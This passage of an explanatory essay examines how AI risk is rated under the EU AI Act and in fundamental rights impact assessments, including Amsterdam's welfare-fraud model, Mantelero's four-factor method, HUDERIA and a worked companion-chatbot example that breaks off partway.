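The city's fairness measure counted every wrong flag equally, whereas a severity-and-likelihood assessment would have described what happens to someone after a wrong flag. An employee might look at the application and dismiss the flag, or the flag might lead to a home visit and a payment that arrives after the rent is due. An assessor would rate these as separate events. The harm would be much smaller than the flagging figures suggest if the human check stopped most wrong flags, but not if employees usually trusted the model.

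The assessment would also have let the city compare the harm from wrongful investigations with the harm it hoped to prevent. Caseworkers flagged about 70 of every 1,000 applicants, and at least half of those investigations, or about 35, found nothing. If the model flagged 100 of every 1,000 and was right half the time, there would be 50 wrongful investigations, 15 more than with caseworkers. At the pilot's pace of about 4,800 applications a year, the city would wrongly investigate about 70 more people annually, while hoping to keep up to 125 out of debt collection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an investigation is compared with a debt, which welfare recipients would be well placed to judge.

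A clearer rule for when to stop the project would have been just as useful. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No test on a sample of applicants can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers didn't meet that standard either. The city could instead have decided in advance to stop if any group's rate of wrongful investigation was, for example, more than a fifth higher than another group's.

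The city would then have known how large a pilot it needed. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, the city would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% higher rate for women. That is four times as many as the pilot covered. Another 12 months at the same pace would have provided the remaining applications, but only if the team left the model unchanged, and de Koning also wanted to use that time to improve it.

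Likelihood estimates made before the pilot would still have been wrong, because they would have come from the same tests that made the corrected model look fair. The ratings also would not have settled the dispute with the Participation Council, because the profiling was certain to happen and the two sides disagreed about whether it was a harm.

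## The EU AI Act: probability and severity applied to fundamental rights

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, combines the two approaches. It applies a definition of risk from engineering to a set of protected interests, many of which come from human rights law.

Article 3(2) keeps Guide 51's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the Act applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues include human dignity, freedom of expression, and the rights to a fair trial and good administration among these fundamental rights. It is much harder to say when a program has harmed someone's right to good administration, or by how much, than to say when a car crashed and what the repairs will cost.

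### How the Act classifies AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk and sets mandatory requirements for high-risk ones. Systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, mainly have transparency duties, and the rest have no binding duties. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels, because legal scholars dispute whether "limited risk" is a separate level.

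Lawmakers did most of the risk rating themselves. Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Some bans apply no matter how likely the harm is. For example, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, apart from listed exceptions. Others depend partly on likelihood. A system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

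The newest ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to a provider if the system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Lawmakers have already decided how severe the harm is, but deciding whether safeguards are adequate still requires a judgment of how likely it is.

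A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already needs an outside safety check. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan or a public benefit. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably fall under Annex III.

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only finds duplicate files. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a program that scores job applicants remains high-risk.

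### What providers of high-risk systems must do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse;
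3. evaluate other risks that come to light once the system is on the market;
4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable groups. The risk that remains after the safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the provider is the first to judge it.

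The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This scope suits problems such as a biased data set or a confusing screen, but it is a poor fit for the objection by Amsterdam's Participation Council that the city should not profile welfare applicants at all.

### When the rules apply

Most of the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in application. The uses in Annex III were due to come under them in August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, set new dates:

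| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| The ban on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, the same rule covers later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A company that sells to private customers therefore has a reason to release its system before the relevant date and then avoid significant changes to its design.

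The European Union now allows providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. This change took effect sooner and should improve the evidence, because without such data an assessor often can't estimate how likely a system is to discriminate.

### The choice of event

Gasiola and colleagues examined what an assessor would need to apply the Act's definition of risk. They found that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify how to calculate risk.

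A probability is always the probability of some event. A forecaster's "40% chance of rain" could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that it will rain for 40% of the day, in which case anyone who stays outdoors will almost certainly get wet.

The same ambiguity affects the chatbot that harms one user in every million conversations. Suppose it has 100,000 users who each hold 100 conversations a year, or ten million in total:

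| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes harm | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A given user suffers harm during the year | about 1 in 10,000 |
| The chatbot harms at least one user during the year | more than 99.99% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99995, if the conversations are independent. These figures and the expected ten harmful conversations a year all describe the same chatbot, and the Act doesn't specify which one to use.

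The choice matters even more for small harms that build up. A single social media post may affect a teenager's mood only slightly, and most posts may do no harm, so assessing one post would reveal almost nothing. Assessing a year of use might reveal a serious effect on the teenager's mental health.

When testing is limited, regulators also have to choose which estimate of probability to use. Suppose a provider tests 10,000 conversations and finds no harm. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful conversations a year if the system handles 10 million. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious regulator could use the upper end of such a range, while one worried about needless burdens could use the lower end. For harms that have never occurred, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, even the range is largely a matter of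 opinion.

### Severity without a unit

Severity is even harder to assess, because many rights violations leave no visible damage. Someone whose data leaks may lose no money but worry about misuse for years, or stop expressing opinions online. People also value the same loss differently. A house has a market price, but it may be worth far more to the family that has always lived in it. When a system affects millions of people, assessing severity also requires tracing what happened to them.

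Money is the usual common unit, and it works reasonably well for the right to property but makes little sense for freedom of expression or democracy. In its 2021 study of the proposed law, the Commission concluded that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money. Courts award damages for some violations, as in the €400 case, but such a payment compensates one person for one act and doesn't show how many unlawful data transfers would be as bad as one unfair trial.

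Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest an ordinal scale, with levels such as low, medium, high and very high. They think assessors could partly derive the order from court decisions, since a court that puts someone's data protection above a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two interests. But that ranking applies only to the facts of the case. If the leak had been smaller or the business more useful, the court might have sided with the company.

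An ordinal scale also rules out calculating expected harm, since nobody can meaningfully multiply a probability by "high".

### Three ways to combine probability and severity

Gasiola and colleagues compare three readings of "combination". One is expected harm. In the severity-first reading, the assessor sets aside every harm below a certain severity and estimates probabilities only for the rest. This saves effort, because probabilities often take a lot of work to estimate. In the probability-first reading, the assessor begins by setting aside improbable harms.

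Three invented systems show how much depends on the choice. Severity is in made-up points, as if the problem of the missing unit had been solved. The limits are 0.7 for expected harm, 10 points for severity and 1% for probability:

| System and harm | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping app pesters a user | 50% | 2 | 1.0 (over the limit) | Set aside | Examined further |
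| A loan program wrongly refuses an applicant | 4% | 20 | 0.8 (over the limit) | Examined further | Examined further |
| A hospital program misses a fatal illness | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 (under the limit) | Examined further | Set aside |

Only the loan program gets close attention under all three readings. The hospital program gets it under just one, even though its errors kill people. The annoying app is ignored only under the severity-first reading.

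### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act gives severity more weight than probability. A very severe harm with a tiny probability has a low expected value, yet Article 5 bans some practices, such as live facial recognition by the police, however unlikely the harm is. They also point to the order of the steps in Article 6, where lawmakers first listed uses that could seriously affect people, and a provider can then exempt a system whose risk turns out to be insignificant. They also see fundamental rights as moral boundaries, so no useful purpose can outweigh harm to the core of a right.

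The facial recognition system in the example intrudes on passers-by every time it runs, so a calculation of expected harm could justify the ban just as well. Better evidence comes from the order of steps in Article 6 and from the new ban on intimate images, where the severity is fixed and only the likelihood has to be assessed.

The severity-first reading is also easier to apply to fundamental rights than expected harm is. It requires only a judgement that some harms are worse than a certain level, and an ordinal scale is enough for that.

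But severity can't explain all the exceptions. Emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but allowed for medical or safety reasons, even though the employee is just as exposed. Gasiola and colleagues therefore combine the severity-first reading with a "balancing analysis", which compares the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the harm that regulation would prevent and the costs of regulation. The right risk class is the least strict one that leaves an acceptable balance. This explains the exceptions well, but it brings back expected harm, which still has no unit of measurement. The analysis is more convincing as an account of how lawmakers reasoned than as a calculation that a provider could carry out.

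### How a company could lower its rating

The freedom to choose definitions leads to what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The chatbot's provider could report the risk per conversation, count only the harms it has observed, and keep few records so that it observes few of them. It could also measure risk as expected harm, or consider probability before severity, so that a rare but grave harm is disregarded. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they can make a harm that is almost certain to happen this year look negligible.

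They propose requiring providers to report estimates under several definitions. A provider would have to report the one in a million and the ten harmed users side by side, which takes almost no extra work once it has the data. This would not help where the provider has avoided collecting the data, so an authority would also need to ask how hard the provider had looked. Authorities could start with the documents that support an exemption under Article 6, but the 2026 amendments shortened the entry providers must make in the public register.

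### Can anyone weigh rights?

Some critics reject applying risk assessment to fundamental rights at all. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, set out this position in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It accepts that companies may use risk assessment to manage their own operations, but it calls people's rights "non-negotiable" and denies that anyone may weigh them against a company's interests. It adds that companies have a reason to play down risks to sell their products.

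Access Now also warned that harmful systems would end up in the low-risk class. One example is software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which systematically misclassifies transgender people, though many regard it as trivial. The organisation wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI system, with the burden of proof on the developer, and bans on uses that no safeguard could make compatible with human rights. The final Act contains bans, but it requires a rights assessment only from certain deployers of high-risk systems.

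Other legal critics want the Act to be based more closely on risk. They object that lawmakers drew up the categories through political compromise, with little evidence about actual harm, and that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. For example, an opaque medical program may diagnose patients more accurately than a transparent one, but the Act doesn't clearly allow a hospital to choose the more accurate one. These critics also find the list of high-risk uses too broad in some places, since it can cover a tool that merely improves the wording of a document, and too narrow in others, since driverless cars fall largely outside the Act. They want the Commission to use its power to revise the list, based on evidence about particular uses.

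*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the related criticism that classifying systems by their intended use may settle the balance between rights and other interests in advance, with little room to adjust when circumstances change. It proposes assessing scenarios that account for the hazard and the vulnerability of the people exposed to it.

More evidence would help in part, but it can't determine how much discrimination is acceptable. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues compare AI with workplace chemicals. Toxicologists can often find a dose below which a chemical does no harm, and a regulator can base a limit on it. Research can show why an algorithm discriminates, but no experiment can identify a harmless level of discrimination. They consider the choice of scale, fairness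 measure and acceptable error rate a political decision.

The right balance between missed cases and false alarms also varies between fields. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person than about acquitting a guilty one. Orwat and colleagues want elected politicians and the people affected to make the main decisions of this kind, and object that the Act leaves many of these decisions to standards bodies and companies.

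Courts already grade interferences with rights, which is a reply to those who reject weighing altogether. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter, a limitation of a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of that right, and be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Judges have to consider how serious the limitation is to decide whether it is proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues cite *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice did this for laws that made telecom companies store data on their customers' communications. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a company's interests can have the status of a right.

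This is a good answer to the claim that rights can never be weighed, although even courts don't trade off human dignity. It is a weaker defence of the Act's formula. A court normally grades the severity of an interference that has happened or that a law will certainly cause, so its practice supports rating severity more than it supports multiplying severity by a probability. A court is also independent and hears both sides, whereas a provider, as Orwat and colleagues point out, weighs other people's rights against its own profits.

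The reply therefore does not refute Access Now's warning about companies' motives. Who grades rights, and whether anyone checks the grading, matters more than whether rights can be graded.

### The unfinished standard

Providers were supposed to get more precise instructions from a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

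The standard for Article 9, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026. The Finnish standards body's enquiry ran until July (SFS, 2026), and the German one was due to run from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A companion standard on quality management is further along. The formal vote on it closed in June, though it did not yet have harmonised status, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

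The draft follows the product safety tradition, and the provider's steps are much the same as in Guide 51. It applies them to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and excludes risks to the organisation itself.

A separate annex on fundamental rights covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interferences. The annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but no binding requirements. The main text requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

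Two providers could therefore set very different limits on wrongful loan refusals and both comply with the standard. Orwat and colleagues had warned of this two years earlier. They expected process standards to leave the decisions on rights to companies, which might then concentrate on compliance instead of considering the risks from the point of view of the people affected. The vague thresholds in AI companies' published safety policies suggest that the concern is realistic.

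There are good reasons not to put a single error limit in the standard, since a rate that is acceptable for an exam-scoring program may be far too high for one that the police use. But the standard could still specify which events providers must count, which would make risk hacking harder, and it could require providers to consult the people affected before setting a limit.

It may be too late to add such rules to the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the enquiry. If the risk management draft takes this route, the committee will leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

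## European rights impact assessments: rating each right separately

The draft standard on risk management is written for providers, and its annex on fundamental rights is optional guidance. The AI Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The Act gives no method for judging the size of an effect on a right, so lawyers and public authorities have developed their own.

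Several authorities have adopted a rights impact assessment by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. It takes likelihood and severity from engineering but gives a separate result for each right.

### Who must carry out an assessment

*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a rights impact assessment from public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do an assessment. A private company that uses AI to sort job applications usually doesn't have to, although its system is high-risk and the provider must still manage the risks.

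The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, it covers the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the information if circumstances change. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval to use the system.

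In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but it can be hard to tell which cases are similar. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, give the example of AI video surveillance, where the same system may be proportionate in an area with a lot of crime and disproportionate in one without.

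### Four ratings for each right

The most recent version of the method is in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a May 2026 note for researchers seeking EU funding. Mantelero (2026) wrote it for the European Commission's research ethics team. Its advice is not legally binding, but Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that its checklist for ethics reviewers includes requesting an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

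Mantelero and his colleagues had already set out the method's three phases in a version for Catalonia. In the first phase, the assessor describes the system and its surroundings and lists the rights it could affect. Mantelero and his colleagues distinguish problems inside the system from problems in its surroundings. For example, a program that decides who is eligible for benefits may discriminate because its training data included too few people from some groups. A program that detects cancer may be sound but still miss tumours because the hospital's scanner produces poor images. The assessment ends at this stage if there is clearly no risk to anyone's rights.

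In the second phase, the assessor rates the effect on each right that could suffer. There are four ratings, each of them low, medium, high or very high:

- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.
- **Exposure** is how many people it could reach.
- **Gravity** is how bad it would be for them.
- **Effort** is how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Tables then combine the ratings in pairs. In the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, probability and exposure determine likelihood; gravity and effort determine severity; and likelihood and severity determine the overall impact on that right.

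The third phase is to choose safeguards, put them in place and monitor whether they work. The assessor then rates the right again to find the residual risk. Mantelero and colleagues consider it essential to rate the right both before and after adding safeguards, because otherwise a deployer can't show that a safeguard reduced the risk. The whole process starts again when the technology or its use changes.

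The assessor never combines the results for different rights, because protecting one right doesn't make up for harming another. Mantelero and colleagues reject the conclusion that a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression has a medium impact overall. They contrast this with cybersecurity, where an overall figure is normal.

### A worked example

Suppose a university uses a program to predict which students will drop out, and advisers steer the students it flags towards easier courses. The following invented table can stand in for all three of the method's combinations. It gives the level midway between the two ratings, and the higher of the two middle levels if there is no exact midpoint:

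| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

The university is worried that the program could affect three rights. The program uses every student's data, though none of it is very sensitive. It often underestimates students with disabilities, who may then give up a career they could have had. There is also a small chance that a few students will avoid controversial subjects on the learning platform because they know the university monitors it.

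| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Freedom of expression | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

An average of the three results would be close to medium, and the university might then overlook the discrimination.

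The separate ratings also help in choosing a safeguard. They can show that changing what staff do with a prediction reduces the risk more than making wrong predictions rarer. Suppose advisers have to interview a student before recommending an easier course, and this cuts the probability of discrimination from high to low. Likelihood falls to medium, but severity is still very high, so the overall impact falls only to high. If the university instead offers flagged students extra tutoring and stops recommending easier courses, the program makes as many mistakes as before, but a mistake now means an unnecessary offer of help. Gravity and effort both fall to low, and the overall impact falls to medium.

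However, the result depends heavily on how the table treats in-between cases. If it gave them the lower of the two middle levels, likelihood would be medium and severity would be high, and the two would again combine to medium. The original impact on non-discrimination would then be medium instead of very high, even though the underlying judgements about the students were the same. As with any risk matrix, whoever draws up the table makes a value judgement that every later assessor adopts by using it.

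### Levels or numbers?

In an interview published by APDCAT, the Catalan Data Protection Authority, Mantelero says he chose a four-level scale because assessors tend to put everything in the middle when there are three or five levels. He also says he prefers descriptions to mathematics because descriptions are usual in the field of fundamental rights.

In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) present FRIAct, a method from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and Bocconi University. FRIAct combines a questionnaire with a matrix and gives each right a numerical score based on severity and probability. They tried it on an AI system called LoanLens.

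A numerical score makes it easier for a bank to track many systems and notice when one gets worse. But a fall from 8 to 4 doesn't mean the bank has halved the harm, because harm to a right has no unit. People are less likely to make that mistake with four levels. However, four levels also hide small improvements, since a safeguard can help many people without lowering any rating.

A questionnaire alone avoids the problem of combining ratings, but Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, considers it insufficient. Questions can guide the first phase, but someone still has to analyse the size of the impact. Mantelero and colleagues also say that no list of questions could cover every use of AI, so assessors should add their own. They think the assessment requires experts in rights, AI and the social setting, and that a layperson can't do it alone.

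### Severity before probability

Mantelero's method gives likelihood and severity similar roles, but another tradition, which comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, puts severity first. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these principles in 2011. Under them, a company judges the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can remedy it. If the company can't deal with every impact at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreversible if it delayed.

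The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, built its own method on these ideas. Its committee on AI adopted the method, called HUDERIA, in November 2024 as voluntary guidance. HUDERIA covers risks to democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and has four parts:

1. The assessor analyses the context and the system's main risks, and considers whether AI is a suitable solution at all.
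2. The assessor consults the people the system could affect.
3. The assessor examines the risks and impacts in more detail.
4. The organisation plans safeguards and remedies, and reviews them over time.

Both methods consider much the same facts but group them differently:

| Question | Mantelero's method | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is the harm? | Probability, part of likelihood | Mainly part of early scoping |
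| How many people could it reach? | Exposure, part of likelihood | Scope, part of severity |
| How bad would it be? | Gravity, part of severity | Scale, part of severity |
| Can anyone undo it? | Effort, part of severity | Reversibility, part of severity |

Because of the difference in the second row, an assessor who ranks risks by severity alone takes the number of people affected into account under HUDERIA but not under Mantelero's method. "Severe" can therefore mean different things in two reports on the same system.

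The reasoning behind HUDERIA is clearest in a 2022 proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. In the proposal, likelihood helps the team decide early on which risks need close study, because a team can imagine more ways for a system to hurt someone than it could examine. The later impact assessment rates severity by the harm's scale, its scope and how far it can be remedied. The adopted method also puts severity ahead of probability at that stage.

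The case for putting severity first is that a low probability shouldn't excuse a grave violation. Suppose a child protection program has a remote chance of separating one child from its parents by mistake, and very often delays some families' payments by a few days. The first harm has low likelihood and very high severity, and the second has high likelihood and medium severity, so both come out as high in the invented table. A team that put severity first would deal with the separation before the delays, which is surely right. Another reason to put severity first is that probability estimates for new systems are often little more than guesses.

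The argument against leaving out probability is that many safeguards work by making harm less frequent. If a second caseworker checks every recommendation to separate a family, fewer families are harmed, but the harm to each is just as severe. An assessment without probability would give the same rating before and after the check, so the organisation would have no evidence that the check was worth paying for. Under the Council of Europe's own convention on AI, states should take account of both the severity and the probability of potential impacts.

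It therefore makes sense to use severity to decide which harms to work on first, and probability to judge how much a safeguard has achieved. This approach is close to the severity-first reading of the AI Act, but it keeps improbable harms on the list after the first round. A team using the Dutch IAMA may drop them at the start.

### The Commission's draft template

Deployers covered by Article 27 will eventually have to use an official form. The European Commission announced a draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers which deployers must make an assessment, when they must make it, and how their duties relate to the provider's.

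The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, the Commission will turn it into an online tool.

The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which requires deployers to identify specific risks of harm. The article doesn't require them to rate how likely or severe each harm is, although the Act defines risk as a combination of the two. A deployer could write that some applicants may be wrongly refused a loan, without estimating how many or describing what happens to them afterwards.

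The article does require much of the information a rating would need. Exposure depends mainly on how often the deployer will use the system and whom it will affect. Complaint procedures affect how easily people can reverse a mistake. An assessor who has provided this information has already done part of the work for Mantelero's method, and adding four ratings per right would take little extra space on the form.

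A simple form has advantages, particularly for a small town or a school that has no human rights lawyer. But if the form requires only descriptions, the authority that receives the forms can't easily tell which of several hundred systems to inspect first. The authority would have to read them all and rate the systems itself, knowing less about each one than its deployer does.

Article 27's list also omits consulting the people affected, which is one of HUDERIA's four parts. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights and aimed mainly at public authorities, warns against treating the assessment as a checklist and recommends that it "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". Amsterdam's consultation of welfare recipients about Smart Check fell short of this recommendation.

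### What providers and deployers know

The people who will have to fill in these forms often lack experience. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts on high-risk AI in several EU countries, including Germany and Ireland. It found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

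Awareness had grown somewhat since the agency's research in 2020 but was still limited, and organisations' safeguards were fragmented, according to slides on the findings. FRA recommends templates, training and tailored guidance with examples. According to a summary by BioDiritto, an Italian site on law and the life sciences, assessments concentrated on data protection, technical matters and discrimination, and neglected many other rights.

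Interviews can't show what share of organisations have this problem. The people who agree to talk to a rights agency may also be unusually interested in the subject, in which case the average organisation may know even less. The interviews took place before November 2025, when the Commission first proposed changes to the Act, so organisations have since had time to prepare.

Assessors concentrate on data protection because EU law has long required a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. This assessment is already supposed to cover other rights. But according to Rijo, Mantelero argues in his note that in practice assessors describe every problem in terms of data protection, which obscures the effect on the other rights. Someone who assesses an exam-scoring program this way might carefully examine how long the university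 keeps the exam scripts but hardly consider whether a wrong mark could end a student's education.

The Catalan network's joint template combines the two assessments, and the part on fundamental rights takes up the last five of its 64 pages. This may be because four ratings and a few tables need less space than a long list of legal requirements. But by page 60, an assessor who has already described data retention, consent and security controls may have little energy left to assess the effects on freedom of expression.

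### The Catalan pilots and software

Mantelero's method has had more practical use than most. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) reports that a working group tried it on four real cases, in education, worker management, health care and welfare. One came from CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, and another concerned AI that helps detect cancer. Adopters of the method include the Government of Catalonia and the data protection authorities of Croatia and the Basque Country.

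In the interview with APDCAT, Mantelero says the aim was to verify that the model worked well in real situations, "and we were successful". He says the biggest challenge was keeping it simple, because most models of this kind have too many variables and questions. The Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) similarly reports that the pilots needed no long checklist and only limited effort from people with the right background.

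The pilots are good evidence that organisations can complete the assessment, but weaker evidence that it protects anyone. The people who tried the method had helped to develop it, and none of these accounts compares the predicted harms with what happened after the systems went into use. Adoption by other authorities doesn't supply that evidence either, because they had to choose a method before the deadline and few tested alternatives existed.

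The evidence for the method also depends unusually heavily on one person. Mantelero led the Catalan working group and wrote the note for the Commission. He says in the interview that he worked with the European Parliament's negotiators on the provision that became Article 27, and that political negotiations then weakened it. His involvement gives him a rare understanding of what the law was meant to achieve, but it also makes an independent test of the method more valuable.

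On 7 October 2026 the authority released the method as free software for Windows, macOS and Linux. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the six steps, which take the user from a description of the system through the four ratings and the safeguards to the residual risk. The user can export the report as a PDF or Word file. The program runs on the user's computer and makes no remote connections, which should reassure organisations that have to describe confidential systems.

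Software can prevent people from skipping a rating or misreading a table, but it can't check whether a rating of "medium" was correct. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. A polished report may even make weak judgements look more reliable than they would in handwritten notes.

### Would two assessors reach the same ratings?

Mantelero accepts that the result "will always depend on the skill and judgment of the expert". In his note for the Commission, he also warns that ethics reviewers may well assess very similar projects differently.

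The dropout program shows how easily this can happen. Its impact on non-discrimination was very high. If a second assessor rates any one of the four factors a level lower, the result falls to high. If a third rates all four a level lower, the result is also high, even though the second and third assessors disagree on three factors.

Occasional disagreements also add up over a whole assessment. Suppose two assessors have an 80% chance of agreeing on each rating, independently of the others. They would agree on all four ratings for one right 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For a system that affects five rights, they would agree on all 20 ratings about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

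Using four levels may make agreement harder. Two assessors who both think a harm is moderate could agree on the middle of a five-level scale, but with four levels, one may choose medium and the other high. This is a reasonable tradeoff for preventing assessors from defaulting to the middle, but it makes a one-level difference weak evidence of real disagreement.

APDCAT's award entry presents the four cases as a test of the model's effectiveness, but mentions no trial in which separate teams rated the same system. According to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *How can we comply with the AI Act?*, more than 70 participants from the public and private sectors applied the model to five Croatian cases at a training workshop in Zagreb in June 2025. If several groups had rated the same case independently, the organisers could have measured how often the groups agreed.

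Such a test would need to allow for agreement by chance. If both assessors choose medium half the time and high half the time, they will agree on 50% of the ratings without looking at the system. An agreement rate of 70% would be only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The organisers would also need to report agreement on each of the four ratings separately. Assessors might well agree on how many people a system affects but disagree about how bad the harm is, and only that kind of disagreement calls for better guidance on rights.

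Some disagreement between assessors is tolerable, since judges also differ on how serious an interference is, and written reasons let critics challenge a rating. It matters more when a rating decides whether an organisation has to pay for a safeguard, because the organisation can choose an assessor likely to give a convenient rating. In EU research funding, ethics reviewers can question such a rating before the money is paid out, whereas a deployer under Article 27 only has to notify an authority.

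From December 2027, those notifications could provide the missing test by letting authorities compare ratings of the same product. Many banks will buy the same credit-scoring product, and each will have to assess it. Their ratings should differ somewhat because their customers differ, but an authority could ask for an explanation if one bank rates the risk of discrimination as low and its competitors rate it as very high. Authorities can compare ratings only if the final template requires them.

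## One system assessed by both approaches

The two approaches are easiest to compare when applied to the same product. Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to teenagers, and a million of them use it for a year. It remembers what they tell it, asks about their day, and messages them if they stay away. The chatbot and all the numbers about it are invented.

### Expected harm per user and year

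The company's safety team lists three harms. For each, it estimates the probability that a given user suffers it within a year. It expresses severity relative to the exposure of one user's private chats, which counts as 1:

| Harm | Probability | Users affected | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses a sign that a user is in crisis | 0.00002 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
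| A user comes to rely on the chatbot more and more | 0.3 | 300,000 | 0.05 | 15,000 |
| Outsiders see a user's private chats | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

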